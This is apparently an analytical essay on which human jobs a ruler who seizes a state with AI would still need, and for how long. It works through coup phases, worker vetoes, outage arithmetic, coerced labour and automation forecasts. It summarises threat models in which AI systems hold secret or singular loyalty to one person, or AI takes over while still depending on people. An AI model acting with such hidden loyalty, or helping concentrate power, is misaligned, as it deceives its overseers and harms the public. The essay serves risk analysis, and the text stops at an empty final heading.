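# Which human jobs a ruler who seized power with AI would still depend on, and for how long

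## What a seizure of power needs people for

A power seizure happens when one person or a small group takes control of a state outside its lawful limits. It can be sudden, as in a military coup, where officers send troops to occupy important buildings, announce over the radio that the old government has fallen, and count on nobody objecting. It can also be slow, as in an executive coup, or self-coup, where a lawful head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes the checks on the office one by one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though stable democracies have seldom had one. Davidson's best example of a slow seizure, given in episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP, is Venezuela. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by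 2020 most people considered it authoritarian.

All of these would-be rulers needed many other people to cooperate. The three Forethought authors worry that AI could end that need. Whether it could, and how soon, depends on who guards the buildings, keeps the power on, fixes the robots and makes the chips.

### Why even dictators depend on others

The argument starts from the old observation that a ruler needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern, and a broad workforce to produce the output that pays for both. All of these people can refuse, so some power stays spread through society regardless of the constitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the same point about a dictator's inner coalition, whose members administer the state and put down uprisings but can also abandon their leader or overthrow him. Hadshar told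 Zershaaneh Qureshi, in an interview recorded in December 2025, that launching a coup, invading a country and running Amazon all take a great many willing people, which limits how crazy the project can be.

Refusal can prevent a seizure of power, when soldiers won't carry out an illegal order, or undo one afterward. Davidson's example of the latter is Ghana, where soldiers took power in a coup but handed the country back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society grew unhappy with how they governed. He said on the AXRP podcast that soldiers are part of the wider society, and that giving orders at gunpoint stops working when the country is visibly doing badly and people increasingly refuse to cooperate.

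The Ghana case is thin evidence. Davidson mentions it in passing, without a year or names, and speaks of general dissatisfaction, so his account doesn't show whether doctors, dockers or civil servants made the difference, or whether anyone's absence from work did. The case does illustrate that taking a state is different from running one, since the soldiers had already seized power and still couldn't keep it. Davidson adds that powerful AI might change the outcome. Ghana's soldiers needed the rest of society to keep the country functioning, whereas a later ruler might replace those people with automated systems.

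### How loyal AI could end the dependence

A ruler has to earn and keep a human subordinate's loyalty, but an AI workforce could, at least in principle, answer to one person from the day it starts. A Forethought paper calls this singular loyalty. It also lists as dangers secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else, and exclusive access, where a few people have far better AI than everyone around them. Its three authors don't think AI will be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. They expect pressure to make it follow the law, and they expect leaders to push for loyalty instead.

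If the leaders win, soldiers who would have refused orders no longer matter, because robots hold their posts. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail, because the ruler gives the strikers' jobs to AI. Even the people who helped with the coup become replaceable. Davidson describes a gradual process in which a president with a loyal robot army ignores one check on his power after another and brings in AI to replace the people who aren't doing what he wants. The ruler therefore needs only enough machines to replace those who refuse, far fewer than he would need to replace every worker in the country.

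Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers around the clock, if each used computation as efficiently as a human brain. For physical work, it cites Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, a cost that might fall below $1 once production scales up.

This argument depends on a large assumption, which the paper states openly. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, and that does physical as well as mental work, to the point of fully replacing soldiers and manual labourers. The paper also grants that full automation "won't happen overnight". If AI could do only the mental work, the ruler would have superb planners, hackers, propagandists and administrators, but would still need people to replace failed parts in server halls.

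That ruler might well take the state. Several of the routes Forethought describes rely mainly on mental work, such as AI-assisted political strategy, mass surveillance, or hacking autonomous weapons that the army has already bought. The ruler also doesn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded before with a minority of troops. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, makes a similar point about AI acting on its own account. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

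There will probably be a period when someone could use AI to seize a state but would still need people to run it. This period may be short. Forethought suggests that once AI can automate research on AI software and hardware, many of these capabilities could arrive at around the same time.

### Three phases and six functions

Which people the ruler needs depends on how far the seizure has got. Seizing means taking control, and lasts days to weeks. Holding means keeping order and services going for months to years. Renewing means replacing machines and chips as they wear out, which is a matter of years. (A slow executive coup has no clean first day. The days that count are the ones in which the ruler overrides the last body able to say no.)

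Six functions run through these phases.

| Function | Seizing | Holding | Renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Occupy key sites, deter or arrest opponents | Guard, patrol and arrest every day | Replace weapons, vehicles and drones |
| Computing | Keep existing data centres up | Swap failed parts, manage cooling | Install new servers, build new halls |
| Electricity | Keep the normal shifts going | Operate and repair plants and lines | Build plants, replace large equipment |
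| Robot repair | Very little | Constant repair with spare parts | Build new robots |
| Transport and raw materials | Mostly stocks already on hand | Deliver fuel, food and parts | Mine and ship metals and minerals |
| Chips | None | Little, while the old ones last | Make chips, and the machines that make chips |

In the first week, a coup depends almost entirely on enforcement, and the other functions only have to continue as before. A chip plant could even stand empty all week without affecting the coup. Over the years, the ruler comes to depend more on these other functions.

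The functions also depend on each other. A security robot needs a data centre or its own chip, both need electricity, and all of this equipment needs parts that somebody delivers. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines therefore no longer depends on them but depends more on technicians, at least until machines do the technicians' work too.

Cotra's essay shows how long the list in the renewing column can get. She asks what AI systems would have to do if every human suddenly died, and her answer includes maintaining the power supply and buildings, mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching those into chips with lithography machines, and building new data centres and power sources. A human ruler would have an easier task, because he would have a living population to pay or coerce and perhaps foreign suppliers to buy from.

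A list of the functions a ruler needs people for may have no clear end. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics and self-driving cars, the moderator Clara Collier said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy behind AI from the rest of the economy. Lee thinks there is an enormous number of unusual jobs in unusual places, while Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of them. Collier's objection applies to any short list, including this one. The six functions have no separate categories for food, water and medicine, which a ruler's guards need as much as anyone.

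### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Automation is a matter of degree, which talk of "replacing" workers obscures. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring it with two thought experiments: how far a sector's output would fall if all the humans were removed, and how far it would fall if the humans stayed and the machines were removed instead.

Her example is farming. If no human could do farm work tomorrow, the tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters would sit idle, yields would fall by 100%, and people would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. If the machines vanished instead and people had to farm like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive.

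To write down her three thresholds, let Y be a sector's output with people and machines together, M its output with machines alone, and H its output with people alone.

- Adequacy is the first point at which M is above zero. The machines limp along unaided, perhaps terribly.
- Parity is the point at which M overtakes H, so that losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the point at which M is greater than Y. People have become a drag, as they are in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer.

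Farming today has M at zero, so it hasn't reached even adequacy, for all its machinery.

Workers lose their leverage over a ruler when M, the output machines can deliver alone, rises above the minimum the ruler needs. That could happen anywhere between adequacy and supremacy, so none of the three thresholds, including parity, marks the moment. Imagine a power grid where machines alone could deliver 30% of normal output and people alone 10%. The grid is past parity, but a walkout would still cut supply by 70%. Whether that brings the ruler down depends on how much electricity the ruler needs. A ruler who cares only about powering barracks and data centres, and is willing to leave homes dark, might manage on 30%.

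Cotra argues that nobody will easily notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because nobody hands real work to machines that can only just do it. The same is true of other sectors. Neither a ruler facing a strike nor the strikers could easily tell whether machines could do the strikers' work, and the strike itself might be the first proper test.

### A machine that could do the job, and machines doing it

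The thresholds measure what the machines already in place can produce, which depends on how widely AI and robots have been deployed as well as how capable they are. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra describes a world where AI could maintain power plants through robots, but people still do it because no one has handed the work over. If the people disappeared, the AI might struggle to build and install enough robots in time to save the grid it runs on.

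Cotra and Lee disagree about how long deployment would lag behind capability. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capability exists, because these companies are already automating themselves as fast as they can. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid prototype that matches a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He told Cotra that he had seen delivery robots from a company called Starship working well on a university campus and had expected to see them everywhere soon. Six years later the company was far bigger but its robots were still not everywhere, though as far as he could tell they had needed no great technical breakthrough. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra,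 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a general reason for such delays: a system that acts in the world has to fail in real conditions in order to learn, which takes time, and people don't like being test subjects.

Cotra notes that factories already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, and asks whether one should extrapolate if production were doubling every year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, the running total would pass a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth, assuming none break. Fourteen years is within Lee's range. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many robots a ruler would need and whether production can grow faster than doubling each year. A ruler who only has to replace the people who refuse might need far fewer than 100 million.

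An emergency would help such a ruler shorten some of these delays, since permits, profit margins and nervous customers matter less to a dictator. But factories still take time to build, and if the people who build and supply them are among those refusing to work, the ruler has to break the strike before the replacements can be built.

### Why the last job automated may stop nothing

A group of workers has a veto if it can make a seizure of power fail by refusing to work. It is a mistake to look for vetoes among the jobs that machines will take last.

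*When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that people can keep their jobs and still have little leverage. Alex Imas forecasts that lasting employment will lie in work where the human element is the product, such as therapy, teaching, live performance and boutique fitness classes. The essay grants that he may be right, but nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike, whereas a strike by truck drivers or dock workers would matter. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet workers in the remaining 20% can still paralyse the country. The essayist doesn't much like this argument because it's hard to falsify: democracies would look safe until the day machines took over the material work. Workers also have to coordinate to use their leverage. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor, scattered and illiterate to organise.

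The same distinction applies within the vital industries. Suppose machines won't be able to do a chip engineer's job for another fifteen years, but will be able to do a grid operator's in five. If both walked out today, the ruler would have a problem tonight without the grid operator, while losing the chip engineer wouldn't cause one until some later year.

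## When an indispensable job amounts to a veto

If one grid operator stays home, a colleague can take the shift, but if all of them stay home, the ruler has a problem. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together, makes this difference precise. A winning coalition is any set of players who can get a job done between them, and a veto player is someone who belongs to every winning coalition. Without a veto player, everybody else together still can't do the job.

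Suppose a function has N workers, and any m of them, but no fewer, can keep it running. If N is larger than m, no single worker is a veto player, because the others can run it without them. But if all N act together, for instance through a union, the union counts as one player and has a veto, because no winning coalition exists without it.

In theory, workers can demand far more if they bargain as one than if they bargain separately. Suppose the ruler receives a gain worth 1 if the function runs and nothing if it stops. In game theory, the core is the set of ways to divide that gain that no group could improve on by cutting the others out. When the workers bargain separately and N exceeds m, the core contains only one division, in which the ruler keeps everything, because any worker who holds out for a share can be replaced by one who doesn't. When they bargain as one, every split is in the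 core, including the one that leaves the ruler with nothing.

In practice only some of the workforce will leave. If a function has N workers and needs at least m, it stops when more than N − m leave. A hypothetical site with 200 workers and a minimum crew of 30 would stop only if at least 171 people left, about 86% of the staff. If the same site needed 180 people to run, 21 could stop it. Automation that lowers the minimum crew therefore makes a veto harder to organise, provided the employer keeps the surplus staff. If the minimum crew were 30 and the employer cut the payroll to 35 to save money, any six workers could stop the site.

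Workers in a real crew aren't interchangeable either. If four of the 30 have to be control-room engineers, and the site employs six, then any three of those engineers can stop the site, whatever the other 197 people do. So N and m are only meaningful when counted separately for each skill.

For a veto over a function to amount to a veto over the seizure, the ruler must also be unable to do without that function or get it elsewhere. Dockers who can close a port have a veto over that port, but the ruler loses very little if ships can unload somewhere else.

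### Position counts for more than skill

Sociologists reached a similar idea by studying strikes. *In Search of Worker Strategy* (Moody, 2023) traces it to John Dunlop, an American labour economist who dealt with wildcat strikes as a government administrator during the Second World War. Dunlop concluded that a strategic worker need not be skilled, because bargaining power came from a worker's position in the production process. Moody's article reviews a book built around an interview with the historian John Womack, who gives the example of janitors in a high-rise office building. Their work needs little formal training, but the offices soon become unusable without them.

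The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure this positional power with input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. An industry has more of it when more of the economy depends on its output. *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (Perrone 1983) examined whether workers in industries with more positional power strike more, and *The Positional Power of American Labor, 1963–1977* (Wallace, Rubin and Griffin 1989) applied the concept to the United States. According to Moody, Perrone unexpectedly found that position had some effect on wages but little on the propensity to strike, perhaps because the threat of a strike alone was enough to raise pay.

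That may be right, but it makes the theory awkward to test, since a strike and the absence of one would both count in its favour. Another serious problem is that input–output tables record what an industry buys over a year, but not how long it could wait for a delivery. A power station and a chip plant could get the same score even if customers can wait only seconds for electricity but years for chips.

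*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright 2000) is the source of the usual terms. Structural power comes simply from workers' place in the economic system, for instance when their skill is scarce or their industry is key. Associational power comes from organising in unions, parties, works councils and the like. At the invented site, the six engineers have structural power because the site can't run without four of them. Getting 171 people to walk out and feeding their families during the walkout takes associational power.

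Having the first kind doesn't bring the second. Katy Fox-Hodess, whom Moody cites, studied dockworkers in Latin America and found that port unions tend to be weak where unions in general are weak, and that dockers there may be unable to use their position at all. She also argues that the more strategic an industry is, the more likely the state is to intervene against its strikers. A ruler seizing power is the state, or is trying to be, so the workers should expect that intervention on the first day.

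Workers could also use their power to win concessions while the ruler stays in place. Wright describes a "negative class compromise" as a kind of battlefield stalemate, in which each side can hurt the other badly, neither can win, and both make concessions. His example is employers who pay above the market wage because watching everyone closely would cost more. A ruler could offer thirty indispensable technicians the same bargain at negligible expense. The outage calculation below assumes that the workers want the seizure to fail and would not settle for a raise.

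### Why coal gave workers more leverage than oil

The best-known historical argument about position comes from *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell 2009), the article behind the 2011 book of the same name. It argues that coal gave workers a political power they had never had before, because industrial countries sent enormous amounts of energy along a few narrow channels, from the mine to the railway to the port or factory, and needed many people at each junction. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries. In Germany, a wave of miners' strikes in 1889 shocked the Kaiser into dropping Bismarck's hard line and backing labour reforms.

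Oil comes up under its own pressure, so it takes fewer workers than coal to produce the same energy. Those workers are above ground, where managers can watch them, whereas coal miners worked in pairs in their own chambers and mostly made their own decisions. Pipelines and pumps replaced railway crews, and tankers needed no coal-heavers or stokers. Mitchell quotes a Lebanese official who complained that a single cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the Iraq Petroleum terminal and refinery there. An article on the website Resilience adds that a few managers can often run an oil system for a while during a strike, so the strikers do not make up the whole minimum crew.

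The network also changed shape, from something like a tree for coal, with branches at both ends and one trunk in the middle, to something closer to a grid for oil. If a strike closed one oil field, companies could redirect tankers at sea to load elsewhere, so the workers' veto over their own site did not extend to the overall supply.

Mitchell also argues that governments understood this. After the Second World War, American planners sent scarce steel and Marshall Plan money to a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean, which they justified partly as a way to weaken Europe's coal miners. If he is right, they removed the miners' veto years in advance by changing what the economy ran on, a much slower method than breaking strikes.

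The larger story, in which coal helped to create mass democracy and oil helped to limit it, is doubtful because too much else changed over those decades, including the strength of states and the welfare systems that made strikes less urgent. Oil workers also fought some very effective strikes, as Mitchell recounts, from Baku in 1905 to Iran in 1946. The narrower claim about crews and routes is much easier to accept, and it also applies to a ruler with AI. Computing is rather like oil, because an operator can move a computing job to another data centre with room for it. Electricity is closer to coal, because a city can only get it through existing lines.

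### How long would the outage last?

Once too few workers remain, three lengths of time decide what happens. Buffer time (B) is how long the function goes on well enough after the workers stop. Replacement time (R) is how long the ruler needs to restore it with other people or machines. Endurance (E) is how long the workers can keep refusing. The stoppage ends when the workers give in or when replacements take over, whichever comes first, and the ruler feels nothing until the buffer has run out:

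outage = min(E, R) − B

If the result is zero or less, there is no outage and no veto. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Buffer (days) | Replacement (days) | Endurance (days) | Outage (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site with 200 workers | 20 | 90 | 45 | 25 |
| Same site, quick replacement | 20 | 10 | 45 | None (−10) |
| Chip plant | 700 | 90 | 45 | None (−655) |

In the first row, the workers give up after 45 days, and the buffer covers the first 20, so the outage lasts 25 days. A strike fund that lasted 90 days would lengthen the outage to 70. A larger fund would not lengthen it further, because the replacements arrive on day 90. No realistic strike fund would cause an outage at the chip plant, because it would have to last almost two years before the outage began.

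Mitchell describes cases in the Middle East that illustrate each of these times. He quotes the historian Hanna Batatu, who judged that every train in Iraq would have stood still if the central railway workshops had stopped for ten to fifteen days, which is the buffer. At an Iraqi pumping station in 1948, strikers held out for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. In Haifa in 1936, the British defeated a strike by having naval engineers run the trains while Jewish workers took over at the port and the refinery. Combining the first two cases is a bit artificial, but if the railwaymen had also held out for two weeks, the trains would have stopped for four days at most.

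Replacement time depends on how many people leave, because the ruler only has to restore the minimum crew of 30. If 171 of the 200 leave, 29 remain and one recruit gets the site running again, but if all 200 leave, the ruler has to find 30. In general, when w of N people withdraw and the minimum crew is m, the ruler needs m − (N − w) replacements. A walkout that barely crosses the threshold is therefore very easy to undo, and every extra person who joins makes it harder.

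The ruler can also start early. If replacing the workers takes 90 days and the ruler begins recruiting and training 80 days before the confrontation, only 10 days remain once it begins, which moves the case from the first row of the table to the second. AI-directed labour, in which people without the skill do physical work by following step-by-step instructions from an AI, might shorten the time further.

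A 25-day outage defeats only a ruler who can't survive 25 days without the function. The formula can rule out a veto, but establishing one requires knowing how badly the ruler needs the function and how many of his supporters would desert him during the outage.

### Can a ruler force skilled people to work?

The discussion so far has assumed that workers are free to leave. An armed ruler might not let them, and at the site with 200 workers he would only have to keep 30 from leaving.

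The classic reason to doubt that coercion works on skilled people comes from the economist Stefano Fenoaltea. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) distinguishes effort-intensive work, where output depends mostly on how hard people push, from care-intensive work, where it depends on how much attention they pay. Supervision and the threat of pain suit effort-intensive work such as carrying ore, because it is hard to fake and fear can make a person carry more. Fear is much worse at making people pay attention, so for careful work masters tended to use ordinary rewards, including the chance of freedom. In the silver mines of Potosí, in colonial Bolivia, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free.

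The value of what the worker handles also matters. Fenoaltea estimates that an enslaved worker in the American South in 1860 worked with about $200 worth of property that carelessness or malice could ruin, roughly a quarter of the average price of a slave. In Roman vineyards, the improvements alone were worth about as much per slave as an ordinary slave, and he argues that such crops suited forced labour less well. A technician in a data centre or a chip plant can be responsible for equipment worth many years of salary. If Fenoaltea is right, these are among the worst places to have a frightened and resentful workforce.

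The Overcoming Bias blog post *Oarsman Pay Parable* gives a related reason: the more choices a job leaves to the worker, the more ways an angry worker has to do harm that the boss can't detect.

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coerced labor can be productive. In their model, an employer chooses how many "guns" to buy, meaning anything that makes refusal worse for the worker, from confiscating identity papers to hiring paramilitaries. A worker who refuses the job is left with what he could get elsewhere, minus the harm from the guns. The employer pays for good results, and more effort produces them more often, so an employer who wants high effort gains most from threats, which reduce each payment. Coercion therefore always raises effort in this model. Workers with better alternatives are coerced less.

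Workers who expect to be coerced have little reason to learn skills that make them more valuable to whoever coerces them, and good reason to learn skills they can use elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a possible explanation of why coercion is fairly rare in work that needs care or skills specific to one employer. But this effect takes years. A ruler who seizes a modern state inherits engineers who are already trained. He might coerce them successfully through the months of holding power, and discover only in the years of renewal that nobody competent is available to replace them.

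Forced technical work has sometimes succeeded. The best-known examples are the Soviet *sharashkas*, prison design bureaus where arrested engineers, including the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, produced serious military technology. These prisoners lived far better than those in the labour camps and could hope for release, so they were motivated partly by reward. Fenoaltea discusses a similar mixture of force and reward in New Orleans, where John McDonogh's building business relied on enslaved "excellent mechanics" who could buy their freedom. McDonogh refused to sell one man for $5,000, though he had set the price at which the man could buy his own freedom at $600. Fenoaltea takes this as a sign of philanthropy more than of good business.

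Forced workers also kept some power. *Coercive Incentives* models plantations in the American South before the Civil War. In the model, enslaved people's protest reduces output so much that, under some conditions, plantations produce less when farming becomes more profitable. People run away when incentives on the plantation are strongest, and enslavers pursue the highly skilled ones who escape.

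A would-be ruler needs much less from forced workers than a planter who wants a profit, because the minimum crew only has to keep the function at an acceptable level. Thirty sullen operators who follow the normal routine may be enough for weeks, which is all the time he needs during a sudden coup. Coercion gets harder when something breaks and the repair calls for judgement, because a guard can see that a technician is working but not whether the work is good. Every forced crew also needs guards around the clock, so a ruler who coerces his technicians depends more on his soldiers.

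### Walking out while the ruler is watching

Refusal is risky for whoever goes first, and people often strike because others have just done so. Suppose each of the 200 workers will leave once enough others have left. One will leave alone, the next will leave after one other person has, the next after two, and so on up to 199. The first departure sets off all the others. But if the police arrest the person who would have gone first, nobody leaves, even though the other 199 were ready to follow.

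Surveillance could therefore help a ruler a lot even if it found only the few dissenters who would leave first. But the same example should worry him, because a site where nobody has complained may be one departure away from emptying. It therefore matters a lot whether AI could detect people's private readiness to leave as well as read their messages.

Small groups can organise more easily. The socialist organiser Stan Weir, whose ideas Moody describes, noticed as a merchant sailor that the crew's informal friendships followed the division of labour on the ship. People who have to talk to each other to do their jobs already have the beginnings of an organisation, and a ruler can't forbid them to talk without stopping the work. Six control-room engineers hardly need a union, but a walkout of 171 people needs something like one, which is much easier to infiltrate.

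But small groups can lose their allies. After the United Auto Workers won recognition at General Motors in 1937, wildcat strikes by well-placed workers sometimes led to layoffs in other departments. Moody cites the historian Nelson Lichtenstein, who writes that this could destroy solidarity in the wider workforce. Grid operators who cut power to whole cities to stop a ruler would run the same risk.

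Amazon's warehouses give a hint of how far software can control people at work. The researcher Nantina Vgontzas argued that Amazon's AI-driven technology essentially cancels the power workers would otherwise get from their position. Moody disagrees. Thousands of people in the largest warehouses still stow, pick, pack and load between the machines, and some of the workers AI directs often can't keep up with the pace it sets, which he takes as a limit on its control. This is good evidence that people still hold these positions but weaker evidence that they can act together, since a worker who falls behind a quota alone hasn't organised anything. A ruler can also jail workers, whereas Amazon can only fire them.

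### Workers the ruler can't reach

Employers have long used jurisdiction to escape laws that protect their workers. Mitchell points to shipping companies that register their vessels in countries whose labour laws don't constrain them, and to Lebanon, which the United States pressed to sign a treaty exempting oil companies from local labour law. These examples are weak evidence about power seizures because they involve firms escaping the law in ordinary times. A ruler who controls the courts can abolish the right to strike at home, so workers need to be physically outside the country to be protected from him.

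If a plant depends on engineers who live abroad and work for a foreign company, the ruler can't arrest them or hold their families. The engineers may not get to decide whether to withdraw, because their employer or government could call them home or order them to honor the contract. If they do withdraw, other customers will go on paying them, so they can hold out almost indefinitely. So can the ruler's own engineers if they manage to emigrate and find new jobs.

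The length of the outage then depends only on replacement time and buffer time, not on any strike fund. The chip plant has a buffer of 700 days, so if replacing its engineers took 1,500 days (an invented figure), the outage would last 800 days. But it would begin almost two years after the engineers left, when the ruler might already have won or lost for other reasons.

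## What surveys and job studies predict about the order of automation

The replacement times given so far are invented. Real ones depend partly on when machines will be able to do each job, which many people have tried to forecast. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest record of such forecasts. Since 2016 it has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

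### What AI researchers expect

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round of the survey, which 352 researchers answered, 21% of those contacted. They gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031, and performing surgery by 2053. Language models could write such essays by 2023, about three years early. Most trucks still have a human driver, though the forecast date for truck driving is not until next year.

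The 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 AI researchers responding. According to VentureBeat, they thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal, and 27 to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house sooner than either. AI has since advanced in research mathematics much faster than they predicted, while electricians still wire new houses. The researchers therefore had part of the order of mental and manual work backwards.

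The predicted dates are even less reliable. In every round of its survey, AI Impacts asked about the same outcome in two ways, and the answers differed by decades.

| Year of the answers | Respondents | Even chance machines can do every task | Even chance machines can do every occupation | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
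| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation of labor shouldn't come later. Survey respondents nevertheless predicted that it would, possibly because of the questions they answered first. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024), they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, before they gave a date for all occupations. Having just thought about a job that is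 hard to automate, they would probably give a later date.

The 2024 answers only appeared in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied, of whom 1,580 remained after those invited by mistake were removed. The survey team isn't sure why the gap is so wide. It also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies, who have worked with the newest systems, are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

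Another panel gave later dates for an easier target. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI scientists, economists and others, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Its definition of artificial general intelligence covers only mainly non-physical occupations, and AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in each. Assuming it comes before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for AI being able to do every task, including physical work such as plumbing. This inconsistency makes it hard to rely on any single year from these surveys.

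Neither survey quite matches a ruler's problem. "Better and more cheaply" is a test that suits a business. A ruler whose technicians have walked out would accept a machine that did their job worse and cost ten times as much, so he could replace them before the surveys' dates. But the AI Impacts questions are about what someone could build, and a ruler needs machines that are already installed, which could take longer.

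### How a job gets its exposure score

Economists have a more detailed method, the occupational exposure index. Most of these indices start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each of roughly 900 occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues had people and the language model GPT-4 go through the tasks and mark those for which a language model could at least halve the time needed, with no loss of quality. Some tasks qualified with the model alone (call their number D), and others only with extra software built around it (S). With T tasks in the occupation, one of their measures is

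exposure = (D + S/2) / T

A hypothetical office job with 20 tasks, 12 exposed directly and six exposed only with extra software, would score (12 + 3)/20, or 75%, because each of the six counts as half. Eloundou and colleagues also list 34 occupations in which they found no exposed tasks, including power-line installers and repairers, and truck and bus mechanics.

Other researchers use records of what people already do with AI. When Anthropic sorted conversations with its Claude models by occupational task in early 2025, more than a third concerned computer and mathematical work, and almost none concerned farming, fishing or forestry. More recently, researchers have begun to estimate how much of a job someone could delegate to an AI agent, a system that carries out a whole task by itself. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) indexes this by occupation and country.

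All of these methods give high scores to the same sort of work. Software staff score near the top, and officials who mostly read, write and decide also score high. Police and equipment technicians have some exposed tasks, such as writing reports or interpreting fault logs, but much of their work is physical. Drivers and line workers score near the bottom. These low scores partly reflect what the methods measure. A language model can't climb a pylon, so an index of what language models can do gives line workers a low score, even if robots may soon be able to do the job. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a job will be automated last.

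It's even weaker evidence of a veto, because the score is an average and a function can stop for want of one task. Imagine a control room with 20 tasks, of which AI can do 19. Its score is 95%. If the remaining task is restarting the equipment after a rare kind of failure, machines can run the room until that failure happens, perhaps for months, and then it stops. In an extreme case, where each task is essential every day, output is that of the weakest link:

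output = min(t₁, t₂, …, t₂₀)

where each t is how well the machines do one task. With 19 of them at 100% and one at zero, the machines' output is zero, so the room hasn't reached even Cotra's adequacy. A low score can mislead in the other direction. If AI can do only five of the 20 tasks, but the other 15 are inspections and repainting that can wait two years, the staff could walk out tomorrow without much effect. What matters for a veto is which tasks are left over and how long they can wait, and O*NET wasn't designed to record that.

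### A ranking by chatbots

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need in order to survive without people, from self-repair and energy supply to the ability to construct a code of ethics. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rated the difficulty of each one on a scale from 1 (solvable within months or a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). The chatbots rated each technology under four assumptions: people are on hand to help, people help from a distance, people give no help, and AI is alone in space.

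In four of five runs, everything was rated harder as people withdrew their help. Self-replication, which would require chip factories, and acquiring raw materials were rated among the hardest. Yamakawa concludes that full independence would probably take more than 100 years with current technology, and much less if people helped. Even with full support, the ratings suggest it could take several decades.

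In the fifth run, Gemini reversed the pattern and rated nearly everything easier without people, and easiest in space. Yamakawa suggests this is because space has abundant sunlight and no regulation. A simpler explanation is that Gemini read the scale backwards. Yamakawa warns against trusting such predictions too much, but adds that human forecasts often lack clear logic too.

The ranking fits the idea that chips and mining matter late, during renewal. But the chatbots were trained on what people had written, so their agreement with common opinion adds very little evidence beyond that opinion. A human ruler also still has a population, so their situation is closer to the case with full support.

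### Moravec's paradox

One old reason to expect physical work to last longest is Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this to evolution, which refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but has had very little time to refine abstract reasoning such as algebra.

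Ege Erdil, in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, used the same reasoning to predict which jobs AI would take first. People are bad at abstract reasoning compared with what is possible, so a machine can overtake them without being especially good. Evolution has had far longer to improve how people see and grasp objects, so a machine has much more to match. This reasoning predicts that AI will take mathematicians' jobs before electricians', and so far it looks more accurate than the 2023 survey.

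A lack of training data would also predict this order. The internet holds an enormous amount of text and code but almost no record of how hard a technician presses on a stiff connector. If missing data is the main obstacle, a company or a ruler can pay thousands of people to wear sensors or steer robots to collect it. Recognising objects in photographs was once a standard example of something easy for children and hopeless for computers, but computers learned to do it once researchers had millions of labelled pictures. If the main obstacle is instead the head start that evolution gave humans in perception and movement, it would be harder to overcome with money.

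### How long could the gap last?

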